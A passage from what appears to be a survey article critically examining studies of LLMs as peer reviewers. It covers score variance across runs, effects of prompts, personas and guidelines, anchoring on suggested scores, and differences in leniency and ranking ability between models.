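The models differ greatly in how much their scores vary between runs. The first number in each cell of the table below is the percentage of papers whose score changed in at least one run, and the second is the percentage whose scores differed by more than half a point.

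| Model | Simple | Default | AI-generated | ACL | Senior ACL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18 / 3 | 21 / 0 | 11 / 11 | 9 / 9 | 27 / 27 | 17 / 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17 / 0 | 36 / 8 | 18 / 18 | 22 / 1 | 27 / 9 | 24 / 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74 / 17 | 62 / 12 | 48 / 48 | 56 / 49 | 17 / 16 | 51 / 28 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85 / 34 | 79 / 20 | 61 / 61 | 71 / 60 | 52 / 39 | 69 / 43 |

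Llama-3.3 is the steadiest model but has the largest errors, while Qwen3.6 is the least steady and has the highest best-match r. A model that gives most papers the same score will naturally be steady, so steadiness alone doesn't show that a model judges papers well.

Some of the variation comes from the scale. The AI-generated prompt requires whole numbers, so any score that changes moves by at least a full point. For every model, the share of scores that change under this prompt is therefore the same as the share that move by more than half a point. The default prompt allows half points, and more scores change under it, but most move by only half a point. For Qwen3.6, 79% of scores change under the default prompt and 61% under the AI-generated one, yet the share that move by more than half a point is three times as high under the AI-generated prompt. Which prompt looks more stable depends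 on whether half-point changes are counted.

The persona had no consistent effect either. Switching from the ACL prompt to the senior ACL prompt cut the share of changed scores from 56% to 17% for GPT-OSS but raised it from 9% to 27% for Llama-3.3. The share may have fallen for GPT-OSS because the strict persona pushes most papers down to the same low score.

Hatzel and colleagues conclude that LLM reviews vary too much across runs to be reliable. This seems right for Qwen3.6 but harsh for Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3. The 40.5% also counts every paper whose score changed in any of three runs, while an author is more likely to wonder whether a second review would give a different score. When one of the three scores differs from the other two, two of the three pairs disagree. Two runs therefore disagree on at least 27% of papers, and on somewhat more if all three scores sometimes differ. By comparison,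 two human reviewers at ICLR give different scores about two thirds of the time, although they use a different scale.

### How far the figures can be trusted

With its best prompt, each of the six models has a best-match r above 0.264, the correlation between two human reviewers in these data. Hatzel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that humans still agree with each other more than they do with LLMs. They may well be right. Best-match r favours the LLM, so it is not comparable with the correlation between human reviewers.

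The size of this advantage is surprising. Suppose every accepted paper has two human scores, h₁ and h₂, which correlate at 0.21 as they do in these data. Suppose also that the LLM's score A is random, but with the same average and spread as the human scores. Write m for the midpoint between h₁ and h₂. The human score closest to A is then

h* = m + |h₁ − h₂| / 2 if A is above m

h* = m − |h₁ − h₂| / 2 if A is below m

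A high random score A tends to be matched with the higher human score, and a low one with the lower, so A correlates with the matched score h* even though A contains no information about the paper. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation is 0.40. On the accepted papers, the highest best-match r of any model with any prompt was 0.367.

This doesn't mean that the models scored at random. The advantage is reduced because some accepted papers have only one review, and it also shrinks when an LLM's scores are bunched together or too high overall. For instance, random scores with half the spread of the human scores would reach 0.31 instead of 0.40. But a prompt can change the level and spread of the scores, so one that merely moved GPT-5.4's scores closer to the human average could raise its best-match r without improving its judgement of any paper. This may explain some of the rise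 from 0.246 to 0.381, but only the ordinary r for each prompt would show how much.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the rejected papers, because nearly all of them have only one review. For these papers, best-match r averaged over prompts ranges from 0.041 for Gemma-3 to 0.194 for GPT-5.4. With each model's best prompt, the highest value is 0.274, also for GPT-5.4. These are probably the most trustworthy correlations in the study, but a single reviewer's score is a noisy target, and the rejected papers are the older group with the loose label.

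The gains also look larger than they are because Hatzel and colleagues picked the best prompt on the same papers they used to report its result. Even if five prompts were equally good, one would score highest by luck, and the highest of five independent estimates is on average 1.16 standard errors above their mean. With 984 papers, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.03, so luck could account for up to roughly 0.035 of the average gain of 0.11, which leaves most of the gain on the full set. On the roughly 330 rejected papers, the standard error is about 0.055, and luck could produce a gain of 0.06, equal to the six models' average gain there. Luck probably contributed less than this, because all the prompts were tested on the same papers and so share some of their errors, but the evidence that prompts matter for ranking rejected papers is still weak.

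ACL Rolling Review Data Collection, the project behind the data, warns that researchers easily overlook whether they are using a paper's initial draft or its camera-ready version. An LLM that read the camera-ready version of an accepted paper would not see any faults that the authors had fixed in response to the reviews, so it could look too lenient.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were run only once. This is a minor problem for the averages, which moved little between runs for the other models. But a single run can't show how often the two models would change an individual paper's score, and the rates for the open models, which range from 17% to 69%, are little basis for a guess.

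Finally, Hatzel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models may have seen the reviews in training. Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, the two models with the largest errors, are unlikely to have seen them because both came out before the 2025 data was first released in July of that year. But they are also older models, which could explain the difference just as well. Lu and colleagues' terms of use prohibit pre-training language models on the data, and access to the files is restricted, so training on the reviews is a possible explanation but not the most likely one.

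## What the prompt changes: strictness, guidelines and rubrics

Telling an LLM to be strict can bring its average score close to the human average, but it hardly improves the LLM's ranking of papers. The ARR study couldn't show this because its five prompts differed in too many ways at once. Qin and colleagues provide better evidence because they had a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, score the same 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers with each of ten prompts.

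### Ten prompts for one model

Five of the prompts form a sequence in which each adds to the one before, at least roughly:

- **Review form.** The model plays an ICLR reviewer and receives the paper, a form to fill in and a description of the scores.
- **Reviewer guidelines.** The prompt adds advice on what to check, such as proofs, weak baselines and missing ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters). Missing support should lower the soundness score and the overall rating.
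- **Conduct and ethics.** Further rules cover objectivity, unaddressed risks of misuse, and speculation about who the authors are.
- **Area chair.** The role changes from reviewer to area chair. A 6 or higher requires clear novelty, sound methods and a strong evaluation, and a 7 or higher requires comprehensive evidence with no major unresolved problem. If the model is undecided between two adjacent scores, it should choose the lower one.
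- **Past scores and lowering.** The prompt gives 5.0 to 5.5 as the typical average at large conferences and describes scores of 8 or more as rare. The model should form a preliminary rating and then reduce it, by about one point in most cases and by up to two if the paper has noticeable weaknesses.

The other five prompts vary the tone and depth of the review. The "standard" prompt asks for a balanced account of strengths and weaknesses. The remaining four ask for constructive feedback, skeptical criticism, a specialist's technical depth, or a quick review with short comments.

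| Prompt | Bias | Standard deviation of the errors | MAE | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review form | 1.460 | 1.157 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| + Reviewer guidelines | 1.397 | 1.160 | 1.526 | 0.392 |
| + Conduct and ethics | 1.399 | 1.148 | 1.528 | 0.399 |
| Area chair | 0.199 | 1.153 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| Past scores and lowering | 0.052 | 1.183 | 0.961 | 0.321 |
| Standard | 1.330 | 1.127 | 1.464 | 0.423 |
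| Domain expert | 1.362 | 1.134 | 1.495 | 0.415 |
| Quick | 1.359 | 1.136 | 1.490 | 0.407 |
| Critical | 0.748 | 1.146 | 1.115 | 0.403 |
| Constructive | 1.295 | 1.148 | 1.449 | 0.389 |

The reviewer guidelines, the sort of advice a new human reviewer would get, lowered the average score by only 0.06 points. The area-chair prompt lowered it by another 1.2 points. DeepSeek scored 87% of papers above their human mean with the bare review form and 53% with the area-chair prompt. One likely reason for the difference is that the guidelines mostly describe what to look for, while the area-chair rules specify which score to give. But the area-chair prompt changed the role, the thresholds and the tie-break at once, so we can't tell which of these changes lowered the scores.

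None of these changes improved the ranking much. ρ rose from 0.377 with the bare form to 0.399 just before the area-chair rules were added, then fell to 0.387 with the area-chair prompt.

### Why strictness lowers the error but not the ranking

The standard deviation of the errors explains how MAE can fall by 40% while the ranking stays put. It measures how much the gap between the LLM's score and the human mean varies from paper to paper, once the average gap is out of the way. Together with the bias, it gives the root mean squared error:

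RMSE² = bias² + SD²

For the bare review form this works out at 1.86 points, and for the area-chair prompt at 1.17. That looks like a big improvement in reviewing. But the standard deviation is practically the same for both prompts (1.157 and 1.153), so almost all of the gain comes from the bias. Someone who took the scores from the bare form and subtracted 1.46 from every one of them would get an RMSE of 1.16, slightly better than the area-chair prompt, without any change in how the model compared one paper with another. (Correcting scores after the fact has complications of its own, which a later section covers.)

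Giving every paper the average human score would produce an RMSE of about 1.2 and an MAE of about 1.0. These estimates are based on the accuracy of SciBERT, the small model that Qin and colleagues trained on human ratings, in predicting the human means, which suggests that those means have a standard deviation of about 1.2. The area-chair prompt reduced DeepSeek's errors from far above this baseline to very slightly below it.

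A rule that lowers every score by the same amount cannot change the order of the papers. An instruction can bring that order closer to the human reviewers' order only by changing some papers' scores more than others. The guidelines and the conduct rules may have done this to a small extent, since ρ rose by 0.022 over the two steps. This small rise is probably real, because with 7,083 papers the standard error of each correlation is only about 0.01, and comparisons between prompts are more precise than that because they use the same papers.

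Instructions about strictness can also worsen the ranking of papers. The prompt with past scores has the lowest bias of the ten and clearly the lowest ρ. Subtracting exactly one point from every rating would have preserved the ranking, but this prompt lets the model decide how much to subtract. Suppose two papers have preliminary ratings of 7 and 6. If the model takes two points off the first for noticeable weaknesses but only one off the second, both end up with a 5. This explanation for the low ρ is a guess, because the prompt also uses modified guidelines. Compared with the conduct-and-ethics prompt, ρ fell most for the overall rating (by 0.078), which is the score the model is told to lower. It also fell by about 0.05 for presentation and contribution, so something else in the prompt probably caused some of the drop.

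The critical prompt states that a critical style "must NOT mechanically downshift scores", but the model's average rating was still 0.58 points lower than with the standard prompt. In practice, it may be hard to ask for a skeptical tone without also getting lower scores. On soundness, scored from 1 to 4, the critical prompt removed most of the bias (from 0.234 to −0.076) but reduced ρ from 0.348 to 0.229, so a user who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the prompt had fixed the soundness scores.

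### What did improve the ranking

The standard prompt ranked papers best, with a ρ of 0.423, although its MAE was more than half a point worse than the area-chair prompt's. Its high ρ may be due more to its review form than to its neutral tone. The five tone prompts have the model score soundness, presentation and contribution before it lists strengths and weaknesses, while the other five have it list them first. Four of the five tone prompts have a higher ρ than any of the other five prompts. One of those four is the "quick" prompt, which asks for only a few short sentences or points per section. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which compares several automated review systems, also reports that review templates strongly influence how consistent LLM scores are with human ones.

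Even so, nine of the ten prompts scored between 0.377 and 0.423. SciBERT reached 0.607 on the same papers, and its lead over the best prompt is four times the spread among those nine. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SciBERT was trained on several thousand human ratings of papers at the same conference in the same year, while DeepSeek had only its instructions. That difference may explain the gap, since what reviewers at a particular conference reward is hard to write down, and these prompts contained little of it.

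The distinction between level and order also helps to explain why some researchers find that prompts barely matter. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrites papers and compares the versions' scores to test whether LLM reviewers favour certain writing styles. In preliminary experiments, other prompts changed neither the direction nor the significance of any effect. Because the study compares versions of the same paper under the same prompt, a prompt that takes a point off every version leaves the differences between them unchanged. The finding is therefore consistent with a bias that moves by 1.4 points.

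### One word in the prompt

A much cruder instruction can determine a review's verdict by itself. *Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) generated 81,850 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2025, using a neutral, a positive and a negative prompt. The prompts are identical except that the positive one includes the word "POSITIVE" twice and the negative one includes "NEGATIVE" twice. The reviews came from ChatPDF, a service for asking questions about PDF files that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o models at the time.

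With the negative prompt, every score was on the rejecting side, and most were 4. With the positive prompt, almost every score was 8 or 9, and the lowest was 7, which occurred twice. Changing one word in the prompt moved a typical paper's score by four points or more, whatever the paper's quality.

The neutral prompt is more informative than the negative one, because a model that writes a negative review on request is only following instructions. Out of roughly 27,000 neutral reviews, 35 gave a 5 ("slightly below the acceptance threshold"), and practically all the others scored the paper above the threshold. The most common score was an 8, a clear accept. The neutral prompt was in effect a milder positive prompt, and a researcher who tested only that one might never learn that the model can give a 4.

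Demetrio and colleagues also compared the neutral scores with the conference's decisions and found that they align only for accepted papers. This shows little agreement, since a reviewer who accepted every paper would produce the same pattern. GPT-4o is several generations old, but DeepSeek-V3.2's bias of 1.46 with the bare review form suggests that newer models still score papers too generously.

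### Reference papers and a tough persona

A prompt can give the model examples of what each score means instead of telling it to be strict. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) combined the two with GPT-5-mini in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*. Their main prompt asks the model to be critical and includes one reference paper for each possible score. All human reviewers of a reference paper had given it exactly that score, and the prompt tells the model to give the score only to papers at least as good. Across 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, the model's scores still averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for the human reviewers.

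Zhu and colleagues ran two other versions on the 991 ICLR papers. One leaves out the reference papers. In the other, the model plays the most critical reviewer on a top committee and assumes that most submissions are mediocre or flawed. The first four columns of numbers show the share of papers that received each score, and the last two are calculated from those shares.

| Instruction | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | Mean score | Chance that two papers tie |
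|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 6.8 | 38% |
| Without reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 7.3 | 53% |
| Tough evaluator | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 5.8 | 56% |

The tough persona gets the average score about right, but mostly by moving papers from an 8 to a 6. Nearly three quarters of all papers now share one score, and more than half of all pairs tie, so the scores are of limited use for choosing between papers. The reference papers lowered the average less but spread the scores out more. This allows the scores to distinguish between papers, though the distributions alone don't show whether they do so correctly.

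Zhu and colleagues also show why shifting every score by the same amount would not be enough. With the reference papers in the prompt, the LLM's scores were 2.48 points too high for ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 and 0.34 points too low for those with a human average of 7.5. Subtracting the overall bias of 1.16 from every score would leave the weak papers about 1.3 points too high and the strong ones 1.5 points too low. Some of this pattern comes from noise in the human scores, because papers with a very low human average include some that happened to get harsh reviewers, and even a perfect judge would score those higher.

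One of their results slightly understates the model's performance. They report that only 21 of 500 rejected papers scored low enough for rejection, but they count only scores below 5 as rejections, and a 5 at ICLR already means slightly below the acceptance threshold. Even if 5s counted as rejections, at least 320 of the 500 rejected papers would still pass, because only 18% of the 991 papers, or about 180, scored a 3 or a 5.

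### Conference guidelines as prompts

Conferences have spent years refining their instructions to human reviewers, so these are a natural choice for the prompt. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, tested them with three open models on 1,500 ICLR 2024 submissions. They compared a prompt that only asked for a rating with prompts containing the official guidelines of NeurIPS, ICLR or ARR, and also had ChatGPT rewrite each set of guidelines as bullet-pointed instructions. The table gives the RMSE against the mean human score, with the official text first and the rewritten version second.

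| Model | No guidelines | NeurIPS | ICLR | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3.06 | 2.07 / 3.08 | 2.91 / 2.99 | 3.18 / 2.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 2.72 / 3.18 | 2.91 / 3.05 | 3.27 / 3.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 2.51 / 3.32 | 2.89 / 3.09 | 3.32 / 3.16 |

Guidelines usually lowered the error, and the official NeurIPS text lowered it by a third for Qwen3-30B. The two exceptions were also for Qwen3-30B, whose error was 3.06 with no guidelines, 3.08 with the rewritten NeurIPS text and 3.18 with ARR's official text. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that the error falls consistently for all models.

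Rewriting the guidelines as bullet points with ChatGPT had a surprisingly large effect. In their official form, the NeurIPS guidelines gave the lowest error of the three sets for every model. As bullet points, they gave the highest error for every model, and either ARR's or ICLR's guidelines gave the lowest. The result for the official texts is therefore weak evidence that NeurIPS has the best reviewing criteria.

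A sample review suggests an answer. With the official NeurIPS text, Qwen3-30B faulted a paper on tabular data for having no limitations section, no error bars and no discussion of societal impact, and it cited numbered questions from a checklist. The rewritten version contains no such checklist. But the paper was an ICLR submission, whose authors had no reason to follow the NeurIPS checklist. If this happened often, the official text may have lowered the scores by giving the model a list of things that most papers in the sample were bound to lack. It is only one review, so this remains a conjecture, but it would explain both the low error and its disappearance. (Rewordings that keep the meaning intact can also change scores, which is a separate problem and comes up later.)

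### Better judgment or a lower scale

A model's RMSE can fall because it judges papers better or just because it scores them less generously. Suppose that Qwen3-30B's errors vary from paper to paper with a standard deviation of about 1.2, as DeepSeek-V3.2's do on papers from the same conference. The drop in RMSE from 3.06 to 2.07 with the NeurIPS guidelines would then mean that its bias fell from about 2.8 points to 1.7. Lowering every score by 1.1 points would produce the same improvement.

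The errors in the table are also all large. Giving every paper the average human score would produce an RMSE of about 1.2 on ICLR 2024, which is far better than even the best combination of model and guidelines. The models' scores are so biased upward that almost anything that makes them harsher will look like an improvement.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence that the NeurIPS text did more than this. They describe the scores without guidelines as clustering at the human average, as though the model were making a safe guess, and the scores with the NeurIPS text as more spread out and closer to the human ones. The scores without guidelines can't have clustered at the human average, because their RMSE would then be about 1.2, not 3.06. They must cluster somewhere else, probably well above it. The wider spread with the NeurIPS text could still reflect real distinctions between papers. A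 rank correlation for each prompt would show whether it does, but the study relies on RMSE.

The prompt without guidelines also differs in its rating scale. It asks for a rating of the paper's "overall quality" from 1 to 10 without defining the numbers, whereas all the prompts with guidelines define them, with 8 as "Accept", 5 as "Borderline" and 3 as "Weak Reject". A decent paper might reasonably get an 8 out of 10 for quality and still be borderline for a selective conference. Some of the apparent benefit of guidelines may therefore come from the definitions. But the definitions can't explain the differences in results between the three conferences' guidelines, because all of those prompts include the same ones.

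### Checklists that add up points

Li and colleagues also tried guidelines that imitate human reviewers. They graded human reviews on features such as length, timing, use of references and consistency, then selected 30 good, 30 middling and 30 bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each group into a checklist of what reviewers praise and criticize. With these checklists as loose guidance, the RMSE was mostly between 3.1 and 3.7. The quality of the original reviews made little difference, and for DeepSeek-R1 the checklist from the bad reviews gave the lowest RMSE (3.06).

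They then made the checklists binding. The model answers ten questions about merits and ten about faults, adds a point for each merit and subtracts one for each fault. The total T, which runs from −10 to 10, becomes a rating by this formula, rounded to a whole number:

rating = 1 + 9 · (T + 10) / 20

This raised the RMSE above 4 in most cases, and to 4.62 in the worst case. Li and colleagues conclude that models should be free to score holistically.

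They may be right, but the formula is also a plausible cause. If a model finds nine of the ten merits and one of the ten faults, T is 8 and the rating is a 9. Eight merits and two faults still give an 8. A paper needs at least as many faults as merits to get a 5, which is roughly the average human score at ICLR. LLMs are generous by default, and it is easy to answer yes to the questions about merits ("Does the paper tackle a significant and timely problem?"), so most papers probably ended up near the top of the scale. With the same assumption about the spread of errors as before, an RMSE of 4 corresponds to an average rating of about 9. The same checklists might have done quite well with a formula that turned a typical total into a 5.

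Adding up points could also harm the ranking. Each fault lowers the score by one point, so missing implementation details count as much as results that don't support the paper's main claim. Human reviewers often reject a paper for a single serious flaw, but a sum of twenty equally weighted items can't give one flaw that much weight. We also can't tell from RMSE whether this happened here.

### Showing the model a score before it reviews

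The most direct way to steer an LLM's score is to suggest one in the prompt. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, did this with 98 health papers from a British university's internal assessment, which was modelled on the national exercise that grades UK research. Two to four specialists had scored each paper from 1 to 4, and Preiss and Yang rounded the mean to get a reference score. They told the LLM that a specialized model had already screened the paper and given it a certain score. The LLM was to start from that score and abandon it only on substantial evidence. In the main comparison, the suggested score was actually the human reference score.

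Agreement rose for all seven combinations of model and prompt. Llama-3.1-405B matched the reference score on 84% of papers, up from 64%, and its MAE fell from 0.374 to 0.160. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with the same prompt, matched it on 55%, up from 49%.

These gains aren't evidence of better judgment, because the prompt contained the answer. To test whether the models simply copied it, Preiss and Yang also suggested each of the scores 1 to 4 for every paper. Llama-3.1-8B returned the suggested score 32% of the time. A model that ignored the suggestions would do so 25% of the time, because one of the four always matches its own score. Llama-3.1-8B therefore hardly responded to the suggestions, although Preiss and Yang conclude that it uses them as an anchor rather than just copying them. Other combinations of model and prompt returned the suggested score up to 48% of the time.

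A good reviewer would accept a correct suggestion more readily than a wrong one. Without a suggestion, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct score 49% of the time and each wrong score 17% of the time on average. When the prompt suggested a score, the model gave that score 55% of the time if it was correct and 24% of the time if it was wrong, increases of about six and seven percentage points. Correct scores had less room to rise, but this rough comparison provides no evidence that the model used the paper to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

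Some of the changes were probably due to chance. Preiss and Yang ran this model with three sampling settings, for a total of 294 reviews. Given the correct suggestion, the model corrected 69 of its 150 wrong scores, but it also gave a wrong score in 51 of the 144 cases it had scored correctly without the suggestion. A correct suggestion is unlikely to change a correct score to a wrong one, so many of these 51 errors must come from ordinary variation between runs, which presumably also produced some of the 69 corrections.

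In practice, nobody has the human score in advance, so the suggestion would have to come from a predictor. If the predictor is good, one could use its scores directly. Otherwise, the LLM may adopt its mistakes. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems (2026)* examines this risk for LLMs that grade other kinds of text. The experiment uses random prior scores that are always below the passing mark. A separate condition mentions only that the text is a revision, to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the framing. The paper concludes that prior scores compromise the independence of the grading.

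Preiss and Yang found that when a suggestion corrected a score that had been too low, the text of the review also became more favourable, with more sentences about strengths and fewer about weaknesses. When a suggestion corrected a score that had been too high, the review contained less praise for novelty. Reviews whose scores stayed wrong changed less, or in the wrong direction. These patterns are partly inevitable, because a review with a lower score will usually also sound more negative.

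The LLM reviews changed in tone but did not add the human reviewers' reasons. Preiss and Yang had another LLM, Qwen3-32B, extract the specialists' points and check whether the LLM reviews covered them, with half credit for partial matches. For papers that the LLM had initially scored too low, coverage of the points in the paper's favour was 0.76 to 0.79. For papers it had scored too high, coverage of the points against the paper was only 0.24 where the score suggested in the prompt had corrected the LLM's score and 0.20 where it had not, so a model can match the specialists' score and still miss most of their objections. The specialists often marked papers down for limited practical impact or international significance, while the LLMs mostly criticized small samples, weak methods and narrow scope. Preiss and Yang did not check Qwen's judgments against human ones, so the exact figures are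 uncertain, but the gap in coverage between favourable and unfavourable points is wide.

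## What the choice of model changes

*Style over Substance?* compares six models. Given the same prompt and the same 504 ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-5.5 gave an average score of 3.55 out of 10, while Qwen3-VL gave 8.02. This 4.5-point gap is about three times as large as the gap between DeepSeek-V3.2's highest and lowest average scores across the ten prompts.

Models differ in leniency, in how much of the scale they use, and in how well they rank papers. The differences in leniency are large and fairly consistent across studies, but it is much less clear which models rank papers best.

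### Three models and one acceptance threshold

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 the same instructions for reviewing 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. The conference had accepted 100 of these as talks ("orals") and 100 as posters, and rejected the other 100. The three groups cover similar topics, so a model couldn't tell them apart just by favouring fashionable subjects. The researchers also removed the decisions from the PDFs, switched off web search, and chose models whose training data ended before the submission period.

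The models had to answer with an even number from 0 to 10, where 4 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 marginally above it.

| Scores from | Median, rejected | Median, poster | Median, oral | Accepted paper scores higher than rejected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 | 69% |
| Human reviewers (mean) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 | 92% |

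Gemini's median score is two points higher than the other two models' in every group, and Gemini never gave a poster paper a lower score than Claude did.

Suppose a conference accepted every paper that a model scored at least 6. Using Gemini, it would accept at least half of the papers that ICLR rejected, while using GPT-5.4 or Claude, it would turn away at least half of them. With a threshold of 8, the conference would still accept at least half of the papers that ICLR accepted if it used Gemini, but it would turn away at least half of them if it used either of the other two. A threshold that suits one model therefore may not suit another. If a provider replaced its model, the conference's acceptance rate could also change even if the prompt stayed the same.

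Subtracting two points from Gemini's scores would fix the medians, but it wouldn't help Gemini tell accepted and rejected papers apart. The last column of the table measures that ability as the chance that a random accepted paper scores higher than a random rejected one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 50%. The percentages are calculated from the paper's Mann–Whitney U statistics, which count these pairs. But the U statistics match the printed p-values only if the study had about 50 papers per category, half the stated number. With so few papers, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the order of the three models is uncertain.

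None of the models gave orals significantly higher scores than posters, although the human scores separate the two groups clearly. The comparison favors the human scores, because ICLR's decisions draw on them. The human scores are also averages of several reviews, whereas each model gave a single score in steps of two, which leaves few possible scores between a decent paper and an excellent one. People also hardly agree on which papers are best, as the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 showed.

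### Twelve models, from 0% to 97% high scores

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences, with one shared prompt and each conference's own rating scale. On ICLR 2025, Llama-3.3-70B scored papers an average of 1.81 points above the human mean, and GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points below it. The table shows the share of papers each model scored 8 or higher, calculated from the number scored below 8, which the study reports as part of an experiment on hidden instructions in papers.

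| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 21% | 21% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.3% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 12% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 47% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 74% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 71% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52% | 72% | 86% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 91% | 89% |
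| Qwen3.5-9B | 71% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 97% | 97% |

Half of the ICLR 2025 sample consists of orals and spotlights (another distinction for strong papers), so a fair number of 8s is reasonable. But a quarter consists of rejected papers. Llama scored fewer than 3% of all papers below 8, so it must have given at least 89% of the rejected ones an 8 or higher. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash gave at least 47% of them an 8 or higher.

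A conference could avoid the problem of leniency by accepting the top quarter of papers by score, but only if the model spreads its scores out. ICLR's scale in those years had only two scores of 8 or above, 8 and 10, so at least half of the papers Llama put in this range must share one score. Picking the top quarter would then be largely random.

The rating scale may also affect how lenient a model looks. Claude Haiku rated almost no NeurIPS papers 8 or higher, but it gave 47% of the ICLR 2023 papers such a score. One possible reason is that NeurIPS allowed a 7 and ICLR didn't, so a paper that would have received a 7 had to get a 6 or an 8. The scale can't be the only reason, because the share fell to 20% for ICLR 2025, which used the same scale as ICLR 2023.

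OpenAI's small models became more lenient and then much stricter. On ICLR 2025, the share of papers given an 8 or higher rose from 40% for GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) to 62% for its successor, then fell to 0% for GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026). The three Gemini models, released over almost a year, barely differ. So newer models are not stricter in general, and a model's leniency is a poor guide to its successor's. The newest models in any of these comparisons are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Stronger models have come out since, and the results may not hold for them.

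Li, Xiong and colleagues also found that the gap varies by research field. Many models were especially generous to papers on machine-learning systems and causal reasoning, and less so to papers on neuroscience and reinforcement learning. The study doesn't report rank correlations, so we can't tell from it whether the strict models judged papers better than the generous ones.

### Close to human scores, or good at ranking?

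*Style over Substance?* has figures on both questions for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its main measure is score alignment. For each paper, the researchers set one human reviewer aside and averaged the others' scores, then compared both the LLM and the left-out reviewer with that average:

alignment = 1 − |score − average of the remaining reviewers|

All scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Claude's agreement was 0.882, which corresponds to an average distance of about 1.2 points on a ten-point range. Agreement was 0.835 for the left-out humans (about 1.7 points), 0.811 for GPT-5.5 (about 1.9) and 0.791 for Gemini (about 2.1).

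This is a fairer comparison than most, because the average excludes the left-out reviewer's score. But alignment is just the inverted MAE, so middling scores also do well on it. Differences in leniency probably explain much of the result. Claude's average score was 4.68, close to the study's acceptance threshold of 4.5, in a sample where ICLR accepted exactly half of the papers. GPT-5.5's average was more than a point lower.

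The study's test on acceptance decisions removes the effect of each model's leniency. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that converts its scores into probabilities of acceptance (Platt scaling), then tested the curve on papers they hadn't used for the fit. If a model scores every paper a point too low, the curve shifts to compensate. The researchers then computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for accepted papers, 0 for rejected ones). Lower is better, and predicting 50% for every paper gives 0.250.

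| Model | Average score | Alignment | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 0.882 | 0.215 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 0.791 | 0.238 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 0.811 | 0.243 |

Claude still comes first, so leniency alone doesn't explain its lead. The other two models swap places, and both are only slightly better than predicting 50% every time. Gemini's scores varied far more between repeated runs than the others', which must have worsened its results on both measures.

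These results are hard to reconcile with those of Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez. Claude did about equally well in both studies, scoring an accepted paper above a rejected one 71% of the time here and 75% in theirs. But OpenAI's model had the highest percentage of the three models in their study and has the worst Brier score here. GPT-5.5 may rank papers less well than GPT-5.4, or the difference may come from the prompt, the rating scale or the choice of papers. We can't tell which, because nobody has run both models in both set-ups.

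Within a single set-up, the differences between models in ranking ability look more stable. Qin and colleagues gave their standard prompt to DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and computed the rank correlation between each model's scores and the human scores in seven research areas. Some areas were harder than others for all four models. After accounting for these differences between areas, the choice of model explains 97% of the remaining variation in the correlations, so the gaps between the models were roughly the same in every area. Qin and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, partly because the models scored many of the same papers.

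### Adding a model to the human panel

PRAIB, the benchmark by Żurawicki and colleagues, covers 1,000 papers, 100 from each edition of ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. Five models reviewed every paper with two prompts, and one model also used a third prompt, producing 11,000 reviews in total. The smallest model, OpenReviewer, is a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that its developers trained further on real peer reviews. The benchmark's main measure of score agreement is Krippendorff's α.

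Although the headline table describes it as agreement "against" the human reviewers, this is the α of the whole panel, LLM included, which makes the models look more alike than they are. With four human reviewers and one LLM, a paper has ten pairs of scores, and six of those pairs are purely human. Roughly,

α(whole panel) ≈ 0.6 · α(human–human) + 0.4 · α(LLM–human)

On ICLR, α among the humans alone is 0.34, so a model that agreed with people no better than chance would still get an α of about 0.6 · 0.34 ≈ 0.20. Solving for the last term gives an estimate of each model's agreement with a human reviewer. The estimate is crude because adding the LLM's scores also changes the disagreement expected by chance.

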